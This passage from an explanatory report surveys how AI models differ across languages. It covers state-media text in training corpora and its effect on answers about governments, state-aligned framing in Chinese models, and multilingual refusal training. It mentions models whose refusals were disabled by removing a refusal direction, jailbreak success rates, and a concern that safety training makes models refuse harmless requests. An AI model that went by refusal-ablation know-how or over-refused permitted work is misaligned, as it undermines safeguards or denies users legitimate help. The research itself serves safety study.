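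Under this compromise, manner can still change what a person learns. Suppose the business plan will run out of cash within a year. The Russian answer opens with this problem, while the Hindi answer praises the idea and mentions the cash in its last line. Both contain the same facts, but the Hindi-speaking founder may be more likely to go ahead. A founder who is used to polite feedback may instead read one mild doubt as a serious warning, in which case a Hindi answer as blunt as the Russian one would exaggerate the problem.

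Because comparing the two texts can't show which of these happens, researchers could show each answer to native speakers and ask them to rate the plan's chances and name its biggest risk. If Hindi and Russian readers reached the same conclusions, the extra warmth would be only a difference in tone. If Hindi readers were more optimistic, the warmth would have misled them. As a related step, Anthropic suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude or the quality of Claude's decisions, then checking whether their reports are related to the values in Claude's answers.

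## State media in training data and answers about governments

Claude's values vary by language, and Anthropic guesses that one reason may be that each language has a different mix of writing. A government can change that mix deliberately by telling newspapers what to print, keeping its own news free to read and deleting criticism. Crawlers then collect what remains. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies to find out whether this affects models' answers about governments. In only one did they change a model's training data and measure the result. In the other five they looked for state text or compared answers, which leaves more room for other explanations.

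### Chinese state text in an open corpus

The team started with China, where the government scripts some news centrally, leaving wording that researchers can trace. They collected about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had linked to government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets state-coordinated media.

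They compared it with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how much their five-word sequences overlapped, and counted scores of at least 0.2 as matches. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% showed copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

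About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues found about 41 matched documents for every document from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia. When they searched the whole corpus for Wikipedia's text as well, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

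### Traces in commercial models

The corpus study shows that state text is available to developers, but not that any company trained on it. Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, the second study tested whether their models had memorised such text. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the output was close to the last ten.

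The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. This was at least as high as their rate for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, many of which were website small print, such as notices that a site does not endorse the articles it hosts.

This is good evidence that the models had seen official wording, but weaker evidence that they had seen the articles. Several of the memorised phrases contain the full official name of Xi Jinping's doctrine, which also appears in speeches and on many unrelated pages. The team partly addressed this problem by testing longer phrases and randomly chosen passages from widely reprinted articles, and reports that the result held.

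### Training a model on state text

The third study is the one that tests for a causal effect. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on scripted news; another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length; and a third on other web documents from CulturaX that did not match state-coordinated media. All versions then had the same post-training in English.

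GPT-4o compared each retrained model's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a model without the extra pretraining, and picked the answer more favourable to China's government. If the extra pretraining had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each model's answer about half the time. After pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the retrained model's answer almost 80% of the time.

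The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web documents answered yes. Both models trained on news answered no. The one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

Because the scripted and unscripted articles covered similar events, the difference between them probably comes from the scripting. If ordinary Chinese web text without known state wording also makes a model more favourable, scripts cannot account for the whole difference between Chinese and English answers.

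The effect was strongest in Chinese, which fits the idea that a model draws more on text in the language of the question. It spread most to languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and also reached English.

The experiment, however, exaggerates exposure to state media. The scripted version was trained only on state news during its extra pretraining, while in CulturaX only one Chinese document in 61 matches state-coordinated media. This text also came last in the model's training, and models tend to retain recent material better. The study therefore shows that state text can shift a model's answers, but not how far it has shifted those of commercial models.

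### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair could be read in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally written in. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for 191 questions on other subjects.

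The team repeated the test on four models, using a model as the judge. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of pairs from Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% from GPT-3.5, 84.0% from GPT-4o and 88.2% from Claude 3 Opus. Each company's more capable model had the larger gap. For several models, the Chinese answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

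The fifth study used real people's questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, every model was more favourable in Chinese. In a sample of requests to ChatGPT about Chinese politics, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or work document, so a slant in the answers can end up in text that other people read.

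Because the researchers changed only the language of the question, these two audits show that language causes the difference in the answers, but not that state media does. People writing in Chinese might describe their country more warmly without any official direction, and English-language writers might be unusually critical of it. Measuring only the gap between two languages also can't show which language's answers are further from a fair account.

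### The audit of 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers, so that one government could plausibly influence much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in both English and the local language, using about 134 prompts per country. A model judge picked the more favourable answer. The team then compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

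The less free a country's press, the more often models gave the answer more favourable to its government in the country's own language. For countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while some other results leaned slightly against the government in the local language.

This is a correlation across countries, and countries with more press freedom also tend to be richer and have more text online. When the team asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern disappeared, so the models are not simply more positive about every government in the languages of countries with little press freedom. The original pattern mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, so it doesn't depend on English-language criticism alone. But people in a country with little press freedom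 may also praise their government out of patriotism or fear. Fear is arguably a product of state control, but it can shape what people write even if no state articles enter the corpus.

All the commercial models in these studies are now old. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues have repeated the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country audit with newer models.

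### How much of each language comes from state outlets

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much state media web corpora contain in many more languages. They searched FineWeb, a corpus of English web text, and its non-English counterpart FineWeb-2 for pages from known state outlets. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are duplicates from different crawls, which the team kept because they would also be in the training data of a model trained on the corpora.

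"State media" here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, which the government does not edit. The labels come from a database that classifies each outlet by its funding, governance and editorial control, according to State Media Monitor's *Methodology*. Li and colleagues merged its seven categories into two, controlled and independent. Multiplying the controlled share by the state share gives the percentage of all pages that come from controlled outlets, which for Uyghur is 17.8% × 58.5% = 10.4%.

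| Language | Pages in the corpus | From state outlets | Controlled share of those | Controlled share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
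| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| English (mid-2025 crawl) | 197 million | 0.19% | 93.1% | 0.2% |

The Uyghur figure of 10.4% is a minimum, because 41.5% of the Uyghur state pages come from outlets with no label. None come from outlets labelled independent. If all the unlabelled outlets were also controlled, the share would be 17.8%.

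Li and colleagues do not break down the Uyghur pages by country, so the pages may not all come from the Chinese government. "Controlled" also includes outlets that the United States funds, such as Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and Radio Free Asia has published news in Uyghur that is highly critical of Beijing. State Media Monitor moved these broadcasters' parent agency from independent to controlled in 2025, and its *The World's State and Public Media Database* still lists the agency as controlled in 2026. The 10.4% could therefore contain opposite accounts of the same events. Every article in WorldStateMedia has a country label, so counting the Uyghur articles by country would show which governments' outlets they come from.

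The label also affects the English counts. The United States has the most English state-media pages of any country, 15.7 million. Of these, 58.3%, or about 9.2 million, count as controlled, more than Russia's 8.3 million.

### Why scarcity gives one publisher weight

State outlets supply about 30,000 of the 166,000 Uyghur pages. The same number of pages would make up less than 0.005% of the Chinese part of the corpus. A government can become a major source in a small language without publishing much, as long as it keeps publishing and few others do. State outlets can afford to offer their articles for free because they don't depend on subscriptions.

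Even if state media make up a large share of a language's web pages, they won't necessarily have a large effect on a model's answers. A model that has read little Uyghur may rely on what it learned from English or Chinese text about Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live. Waight and colleagues' audit covers Turkmenistan and Serbia, but not Uyghur, Belarusian or Khmer. Researchers could compare the state-controlled share of each language's text with the slant of the models' answers. If state text causes the slant, this share should predict it better than a general press-freedom score does.

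Scarcity can also affect chatbots that search for articles before they answer, even if their training data contained no state media. Li and colleagues tested this with four models and 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. In one condition, a question in Russian came with articles from Russian state outlets only, which resembles searching in a language that one state dominates. In the other, it came with articles from all the countries that claim the territory. The mixed articles made answers more consistent across languages in every model, but not more accurate. Adding state media reduced agreement with Wikipedia about who owns the territory in half of the 16 combinations of model and search method, and increased it in only two.

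### What remains when independent outlets opt out

Publishers can tell crawlers not to copy their sites, and many news organisations now do so to stop AI companies from using their work without payment. If independent outlets do this more often than state-controlled ones, the state-controlled share of the training data grows even when no government publishes anything new. Suppose a corpus has 60 pages from independent outlets and 40 from state-controlled ones. If nine tenths of the independent pages are removed, 6 remain, and the state-controlled share rises from 40% to 87%.

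Something similar seems to have happened in English, where the controlled share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute a jump in 2016 to controlled outlets, whose pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. They attribute a second jump, from 2024, to opt-outs, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They infer the cause from these page counts, so changes in how Common Crawl picks pages could also have contributed.

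The 93% is easy to misread because state media of both kinds make up a tiny part of English text. The main change between the first and last crawls was the fall in independent public broadcasters, from about 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

Relabelling the American broadcasters doesn't explain the trend either. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82% when they used the 2022 labels instead.

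The loss could be more serious in a smaller language. Independent outlets supply nearly 7% of all Hausa pages. They are probably foreign broadcasters, since all the Nigerian state outlets in the dataset are classified as controlled. If these independent outlets opted out, the Hausa data would lose a large amount of professionally written news that few other publishers could replace.

### Why Chinese shows an effect with so few state pages

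State outlets supply 0.2% of Chinese pages, and some of those outlets are in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Outlets from mainland China have about 419,000 pages in all languages other than English combined, so they make up at most 0.07% of the Chinese text. That seems too little to produce the gaps that Waight and colleagues found.

The 0.2% figure is low partly because it counts very few sites. Li and colleagues' list has 1,183 web addresses for the whole world, while Waight and colleagues used a list of 3,383 news websites in mainland China alone and also searched for government domains. The news sites and government domains together supplied 7.6% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Many of the news sites are commercial, so the 7.6% is not a measure of state text, but Chinese censorship applies to them too.

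Republished text explains another part. Only 12.2% of the documents that matched state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site. Matched documents on those sites make up 0.2% of the Chinese corpus, and those on other sites make up 1.4%. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotechnology company's site, a machinery maker's site and a site for reading novels. A count based on web addresses would miss the matched pages on sites like these.

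Most of the matched pages share passages with a state article rather than reprinting it in full. Waight and colleagues think state media text enters the corpus more often through the spread of standard official wording than through the copying of whole articles. The match rate is far above 1.64% on pages about the Communist Party, and a model's answer to a question about the Party probably draws mostly on those pages.

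Republication explains why state wording appears in much more of the corpus than state websites account for, but nobody has shown that it causes the slant in commercial models. Censorship could also cause the slant, but it is harder to measure because researchers can count copied sentences but not critical articles that were deleted or never written. Censorship could also explain why ordinary web documents made Llama 2 more favourable to the government. To separate the effects of republication and censorship, researchers could pretrain one model on the full Chinese corpus and another on the same corpus without the matched documents. Any difference between the models would come from the republished wording, and any slant left in the second would need another explanation.

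Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot on a subject, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Chinese state media clearly meet the first two conditions, but the third fits Turkmen much better than Chinese.

### The language of the question or the developer of the model

Chinese developers must follow their government's rules on AI, so a model's slant may come from the company that made it rather than from the language of its training text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two influences in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine open-weight models that process both images and text, seven from China and two from elsewhere. They showed the models politically sensitive pictures, or named the subjects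 in text, and asked for a description in Chinese or English.

A model judge marked whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's official account, for example by describing a detention facility in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. The team calls this state-aligned framing. Across all 21,708 answers, its rate was 16.0% in Chinese and 5.9% in English.

| Models | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
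|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Two other models | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| All nine | 16.0% | 5.9% |

Every model had a higher rate in Chinese than in English, so the language effect isn't limited to models from Chinese developers. The developer seems to matter about as much as the language, since Chinese models asked in English had nearly the same rate as foreign models asked in Chinese. But the overall figures mostly describe Chinese models. If Chinese and foreign models were weighted equally, the rates would be about 12.6% in Chinese and 4.4% in English.

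The evidence for the developer effect is weaker, because only two of the models came from outside China. The gap between the Chinese models and these two was about threefold when one judge model rated the answers but 1.6-fold when another did, and it was not statistically significant at the level of whole models. Both judges also missed more than half of the answers that most human experts had marked as state-aligned, so the true rates of state-aligned answers are probably higher.

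Other comparisons point more strongly to the developer's influence. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, answered more favourably about China than GPT-4o did for 99% of their prompts, even though both models answered in Chinese. Pan and Xu tested nine text-only models on 145 political questions and, as Yang and colleagues note, found that language had a much smaller effect than the model's origin.

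State-aligned framing can also vary widely among one company's models. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 4.8% to 33.0% of answers, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out the central fact. The newer models also differed in size and design, so changes in post-training are only one possible cause of the shift.

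Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the language effect could come from either pretraining or post-training. Alibaba could have trained Qwen to follow the official account more closely in Chinese, but the developers of the two foreign models had no obvious reason to do so. The foreign models' fourfold increase from English to Chinese is therefore better evidence that the pretraining text has an effect, although it comes from only two models.

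### Russian and Ukrainian

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four open-weight models based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, including two that other developers had adapted for Ukrainian and one adapted for Russian. If a language always carried the views of the state that dominates it, any model should be more sympathetic to Moscow when asked in Russian, and a model adapted for Russian speakers should be the most sympathetic.

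The researchers chose ten disputes about Ukraine, such as whether its government is a Nazi regime. For each, the model had to divide 100% between the well-documented position and the Russian state's. The table shows the average share the model gave the well-documented position when the researchers used a detailed Russian prompt to ask it to weigh the evidence like a neutral historian.

| Model | Adapted for | Documented position |
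|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | neither (the base model) | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Saiga, the Russian model, was the most resistant to the Russian narratives, and Lapa, a Ukrainian model, was the least. On the question of a Nazi regime, Saiga gave the documented position 95% of the time and Lapa 30%. Both models listed similar facts, but Saiga labelled the Russian claims propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate historical arguments. Relative to the four-model average, Lapa did worse in Russian than in Ukrainian or English, while Saiga did better in Russian than in the other two languages.

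Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text may have included Russian-language journalism and scholarship that rebuts these claims, while Lapa's may have been mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian. They did not examine either dataset, so this is a guess. Their explanation would fit the conditions Waight and colleagues propose, because many people outside Russia write in Russian, including critics of its government.

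MamayLM did almost as well as Saiga, so the results don't show that adapting a model for Ukrainian makes it more vulnerable. The results come from only ten disputes and one or two models of each kind, and they depend heavily on the form of the question. With a short, conversational prompt in Russian, MamayLM lost its advantage and scored close to the average of the four models. When asked whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave that position 75% in the short format. In the detailed format it gave only 35%, right after writing that the evidence for the position was stronger.

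## Adding safety training in more languages

Training a finished model on extra safety examples takes much less compute than pretraining it again. It also shows how much of the safety gap post-training alone can close, because the pretrained model stays the same.

### Two early results that seem to conflict

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that safety training in high-resource languages made a model safer, while the same training in low-resource languages helped little, which they attributed to pretraining. As Lemofouet and colleagues note in their review, Shen's team also found that models follow instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, and examples of refusals do not teach a model to understand a language.

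The same year, Li, Yong and Bach reported in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that English training alone could change behaviour in many languages. They trained several models to prefer harmless continuations of English text over toxic ones. In one of these models, mGPT, the average rate of toxic continuations across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

Both results could be right, because the two teams used different tasks, models and languages. A model can avoid toxic continuations by making insults and slurs less likely, whatever the text is about. To refuse a harmful request, it has to interpret the request and generate a sensible reply. Shen's team trained Llama 2, whose original training text was mostly English, while mGPT's covered dozens of languages. The 17 languages, which included Czech and Hindi, all have far more web text than Yoruba.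 English safety training may carry over to languages a model already handles well, while training in a language it can barely handle may achieve little.

### Refusal training in twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) compared several mixes of training languages. They built RefusEU, a twelve-language dataset of harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. Language models generated all of the data, and two filter models checked the labels. Each language has 2,889 pairs of answers for training and 1,400 requests for testing.

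The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a copy of itself from before the training:

margin = [log P_new(refusal) − log P_old(refusal)] − [log P_new(harmful answer) − log P_old(harmful answer)]

The margin grows when the refusal becomes more likely or the harmful answer less likely. DPO adjusts the model to lower the penalty −log σ(0.1 × margin), where σ is the logistic function, so a larger margin means a lower penalty.

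The team started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals an outside developer had disabled by removing the refusal direction. This makes the effect of the new training easier to see, but the models may still hold much of what Meta's safety training taught them, so the new pairs could be restoring old behaviour more than teaching it. The table gives averages for Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the team calls low-resource. (By MultiJail's definition, Czech is high-resource.)

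| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, unsafe | 8B, answers in the user's language | 70B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (refusals disabled) | 0 | 59.0% | 84.4% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 47.3% | 9.1% |
| six larger languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 69.3% | 5.2% |
| all except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 69.9% | 2.9% |
| all twelve | 34,668 | 6.0% | 70.3% | 0.8% |
| Meta's original model | – | 18.5% | 99.7% | 4.4% |

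Safety training in English alone removed most of the 70B model's unsafe answers but left a clear gap between languages. The rate of unsafe responses was 0.05% in English, 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. After training in all twelve languages, the rate was no higher than 1.5% in any language. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough.

The design can't show that the extra languages made the difference, because the twelve-language run also had twelve times as many pairs. A run with 34,668 English pairs would have separated the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. The test also favours the trained models, since its requests came from the same process as the training data. In addition, the two filters that checked the training data also graded most of the answers.

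The team writes that training on all twelve languages gave the lowest unsafe-response rates at both model sizes, but in its own figures the 8B model had lower rates when trained on English alone.

### Why the language of the reply matters

The 8B model's low unsafe-response rate after English training is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the model replied in the user's language to fewer than half of the requests, and to only 23% of those in Slovak. An English refusal counts as safe, but a Slovak speaker may not be able to read it, and it is little evidence of how the model behaves when it does reply in Slovak. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore report how often each model replies in the user's language alongside its unsafe-response rate.

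Training on more languages did not reliably stop models from answering in the wrong language. After training on all twelve languages, the 8B model answered only 22% of French requests in French, while the 70B model almost always used the right language, whatever mix it was trained on. Model size may not fully explain this difference, because the 8B model with its refusals disabled already switched languages in 16% of its answers to requests in the six smaller languages before this training.

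OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b is an extreme case. It would rank first on a test that counted only unsafe answers, because its unsafe-response rate was below 2% in every language. But it replied in the user's language to only 14% of requests in the six smaller languages. It almost always gave the same one-sentence refusal in English.

### Whether training in a related language helps

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using the same number of pairs for each. After training in Polish, the model gave unsafe answers 5.6% of the time in Czech, a closely related language, compared with 14.7% in Lithuanian and 19.6% in Latvian. They conclude that safety transfers better between related languages.

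Their figures only weakly support this. Lithuanian and Latvian had high rates of unsafe answers after training in almost any other language, and training in one did not make answers in the other much safer. After training in Latvian, 18.0% of Lithuanian answers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% after training in Italian and 3.4% after training in English. Training in English also reduced unsafe answers in Polish more than training in Czech did, and in Czech more than training in Polish did. The same was true of Spanish and Portuguese. How well the model knows the language of the training examples may matter more than how closely the languages are related, although the rates for English-trained models are also low partly because these models reply in English.

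### Learning from the model's own English refusals

RefusEU requires a refusal and a harmful answer in each language, but the models that write these answers are least reliable in the languages where such answers are most needed. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a model learn from a copy of itself. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. Here both are copies of the same model, and the teacher does better only because it gets a more helpful prompt.

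1. The student gets a harmful request in, say, Bengali, and nothing else.
2. The teacher gets the Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. This brings out the refusals that the model learned in English.
3. One of the two writes an answer. In the "on-policy" version of the method it is the student, and in the "off-policy" version it is the teacher.
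4. At each token of that answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher stays fixed.

Some tokens matter more than others. The word that turns a reply into a refusal should count for more than a comma, so each token gets a weight:

weight = (teacher's certainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

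The teacher's certainty is close to 1 when one token stands out and close to 0 when many seem equally likely. In a hypothetical example, the teacher has a certainty of 0.9 that the next word should be "cannot", and the student gives that word a probability of 0.2. The weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student had given "cannot" a probability of 0.95, the weight would be 0.045. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the answer.

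The team trained four models on XSafety requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them on MultiJail's ten languages. It compared the method with DPO and with the reward-gap optimization introduced in *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The reward gap is how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. If the gap is 8 in English and 3 in Javanese, MPO trains the model to bring the Javanese gap closer to 8. In this comparison, both DPO and MPO used pairs of answers that GPT-4o had written in each training language.

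The table shows failure rates averaged over the ten languages. Qin and colleagues count both unsafe and invalid answers as failures, so these figures are not comparable with the unsafe-response rates above.

| Model | Before training | DPO | MPO | Self-distillation (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% | 8.4% | 11.8% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 5.9% |
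| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.4% | 10.0% |

Llama 3's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, even though neither language was in the training data. This is strong evidence that post-training can close much of the gap even in languages with little web text. Llama 3 must already have understood enough Swahili to connect the requests with what it had learned in English.

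Qwen3's failure rate in Swahili was still 67.6% after training, largely because of its poor command of the language. Only 6.7% of its answers were unsafe, while 61% were invalid. In one case, the model correctly identified a request as harmful in its English reasoning, then gave a nonsensical answer in Swahili. This fits the view of Shen's team that pretraining sets a limit, since the later training could teach Qwen3 how to handle harmful requests but not how to write Swahili.

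The comparison between methods is less certain, because the researchers who ran it had developed one of the methods. MPO did better than DPO in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but in this rerun it did worse than DPO on three of the four models. The measured failure rates also depend on which model judges the responses. On a second set of harmful requests, Qwen3's failure rate was 9.1% after MPO and 7.6% after on-policy self-distillation when GPT-4o was the judge, and 5.3% and 4.2% when GPT-5.5 was.

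Self-distillation still needs accurate translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in at least one language, which doesn't have to be English. When the team used Chinese for Qwen3, the failure rate was 11.8%, only slightly higher than with English.

### Combining layers from two models

In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) skip safety training in the target language. They train one copy of a model on 2,000 English safety examples and another on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in a target language such as Korean. They then combine the two copies into a third model, layer by layer. For each layer, they calculate what share of each copy's total change during training occurred there, and use the layer from the copy with the larger share. If the shares are nearly equal, they average the two versions of the layer.

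They tested Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, with two judge models. Each cell gives both judges' average unsafe-response rates on MultiJail.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| original | 46.0% / 32.6% | 41.4% / 22.2% |
| trained on the local language | 53.9% / 37.8% | 51.9% / 32.3% |
| trained on English safety data | 24.2% / 16.0% | 41.3% / 21.6% |
| combined, layer by layer | 31.4% / 18.7% | 38.1% / 21.5% |

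Ordinary language training made both models less safe, though it was meant only to improve their command of the language. Developers who adapt an open model for their own language could weaken its safeguards without noticing. Combining the layers repaired this damage, but in Llama the copy with only English safety training was even safer than the combined model. That copy scored only one or two points lower on tests of knowledge, reading and maths. For Qwen3, combining layers made no clear difference in Swahili, where self-distillation also worked poorly.

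The judges disagreed widely. For the original Llama in Swahili, one rated 55.9% of responses unsafe and the other 14.7%. People who checked 50 answers in each language, using Korean translations, agreed with the two judges on only 64% and 70% of the Swahili answers. Small differences between methods in Swahili therefore mean very little.

### What the extra training costs

In 2023, Deng and colleagues, who created MultiJail, had ChatGPT write 15 unsafe and 35 ordinary requests in English, with answers, and translate them into nine languages. Training ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples lowered its average unsafe-response rate outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%, and from 80.9% to 60.0% when the requests came with a jailbreak text. As the team increased the share of unsafe requests in the training data, the model became safer but less accurate on reasoning and common-sense questions. They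 suspect that the refusals were too brief, and that longer explanations of why a request is harmful might reduce accuracy less.

The damage can be much worse. When Qin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to imitate safe answers written by GPT-4o, its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to pick one. DPO lowered the score to 41.5%, while MPO and on-policy self-distillation left it almost unchanged. The same imitation training lowered Qwen3's score by only about five points and improved its maths.

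Multiple-choice tests can also miss the damage. In the RefusEU experiment, scores on a knowledge test barely changed for either the 8B or the 70B model. But when a judge model rated short writing tasks, such as rephrasing a text or making a polite request, the 70B model's average correctness score in the six smaller languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31 out of 5 after training on all twelve languages. The 8B model's score fell less, from an already low 2.05 to 1.71. Krasnodębska and colleagues' claim that larger models lose less holds for these tasks only in comparison with Meta's original models, where the 8B model ended up 0.96 points lower and the 70B model 0.70 points lower. These figures are rough because there were only 50 tasks per language. In these languages, the 8B model did better when the request was translated into English and the answer translated back than when it answered directly.

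The RefusEU experiment did not measure how often models refused harmless requests. Every request in its training data is meant to be harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so nothing in the training discourages a model from refusing too much. Some of the drop in correctness could be due to such refusals, but the scores do not separate them from other bad answers. Qin and colleagues caution that a teacher with a low failure rate may still refuse too often. School maths and general-knowledge questions can't reveal this because they look nothing like harmful requests. A better test would use harmless requests closely matched to harmful ones, as Ifebi and colleagues did. Even Aziz and colleagues' detector-based method made models refuse slightly more harmless requests.

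Safety training can make a model less safe, even when the training answers look safe to a filter. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which Max Zhang and colleagues trained open multilingual models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. The success rate of jailbreaks then rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues blamed ambiguous answers that were neither clear refusals nor clear help, and removing these from the training data reduced the harm.

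### Separate filters

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a second, smaller model that checks requests and answers. Most such filters work best in English, and recent ones try to fix this with local data. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, SEALGuard, trained on translated and locally sourced prompts in nine languages, had a success rate 48% higher than Meta's Llama Guard in Southeast Asian languages. LionGuard 2, built for Singapore and its mix of English with other languages, did better than commercial filters across 17 tests, and adding directly translated training data made it worse. Tests for these filters vary in how local they are. PolyGuard's test combines real conversations in many languages with translated English prompts, while SEA-SafeguardBench uses prompts in Southeast Asian languages about risks specific to the region. A cheaper option is to translate each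 message into English and check the translation. For detecting toxic language, this works better than multilingual filters in most low-resource languages, but a translation can lose the local meaning that made a message harmful.

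## Changing the language mix of the pretraining data

Safety training and separate filters do not change a model's pretraining. Developers who train a new model can also change which languages it learns from, most obviously by giving small languages a larger share of the data. The effect depends first on how much text exists in those languages.

### Raising a small language's share

The usual method is temperature sampling. The developer raises each language's amount of text to a power between 0 and 1, then makes its share of the mixture proportional to the result:

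share of a language = (its tokens)^power / sum of (tokens)^power over all languages

A power of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and a power of 0 gives every language the same share. In an invented corpus with 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, a power of 0.3 gives English a weight of 1,000^0.3 = 7.94 and Swahili a weight of 1^0.3 = 1, so Swahili makes up 1/8.94, or 11%, of the mixture. If the model trains on a trillion tokens, 112 billion of them must be Swahili, so it goes through the 1 billion available tokens about 112 times.

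Each pass helps less than the one before. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, and that the benefit of further passes eventually disappears. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs on text from Common Crawl, describe the decline with this formula for more than one pass:

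value of the text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ × (passes − 1))) / λ]

U is the amount of distinct text, and λ sets how fast the benefit fades. The value never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), however many passes the model makes. The table applies this to the Swahili example, with an invented λ of 0.1.

| Power | Swahili share of the mixture | Passes over the Swahili text | Value in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 billion |
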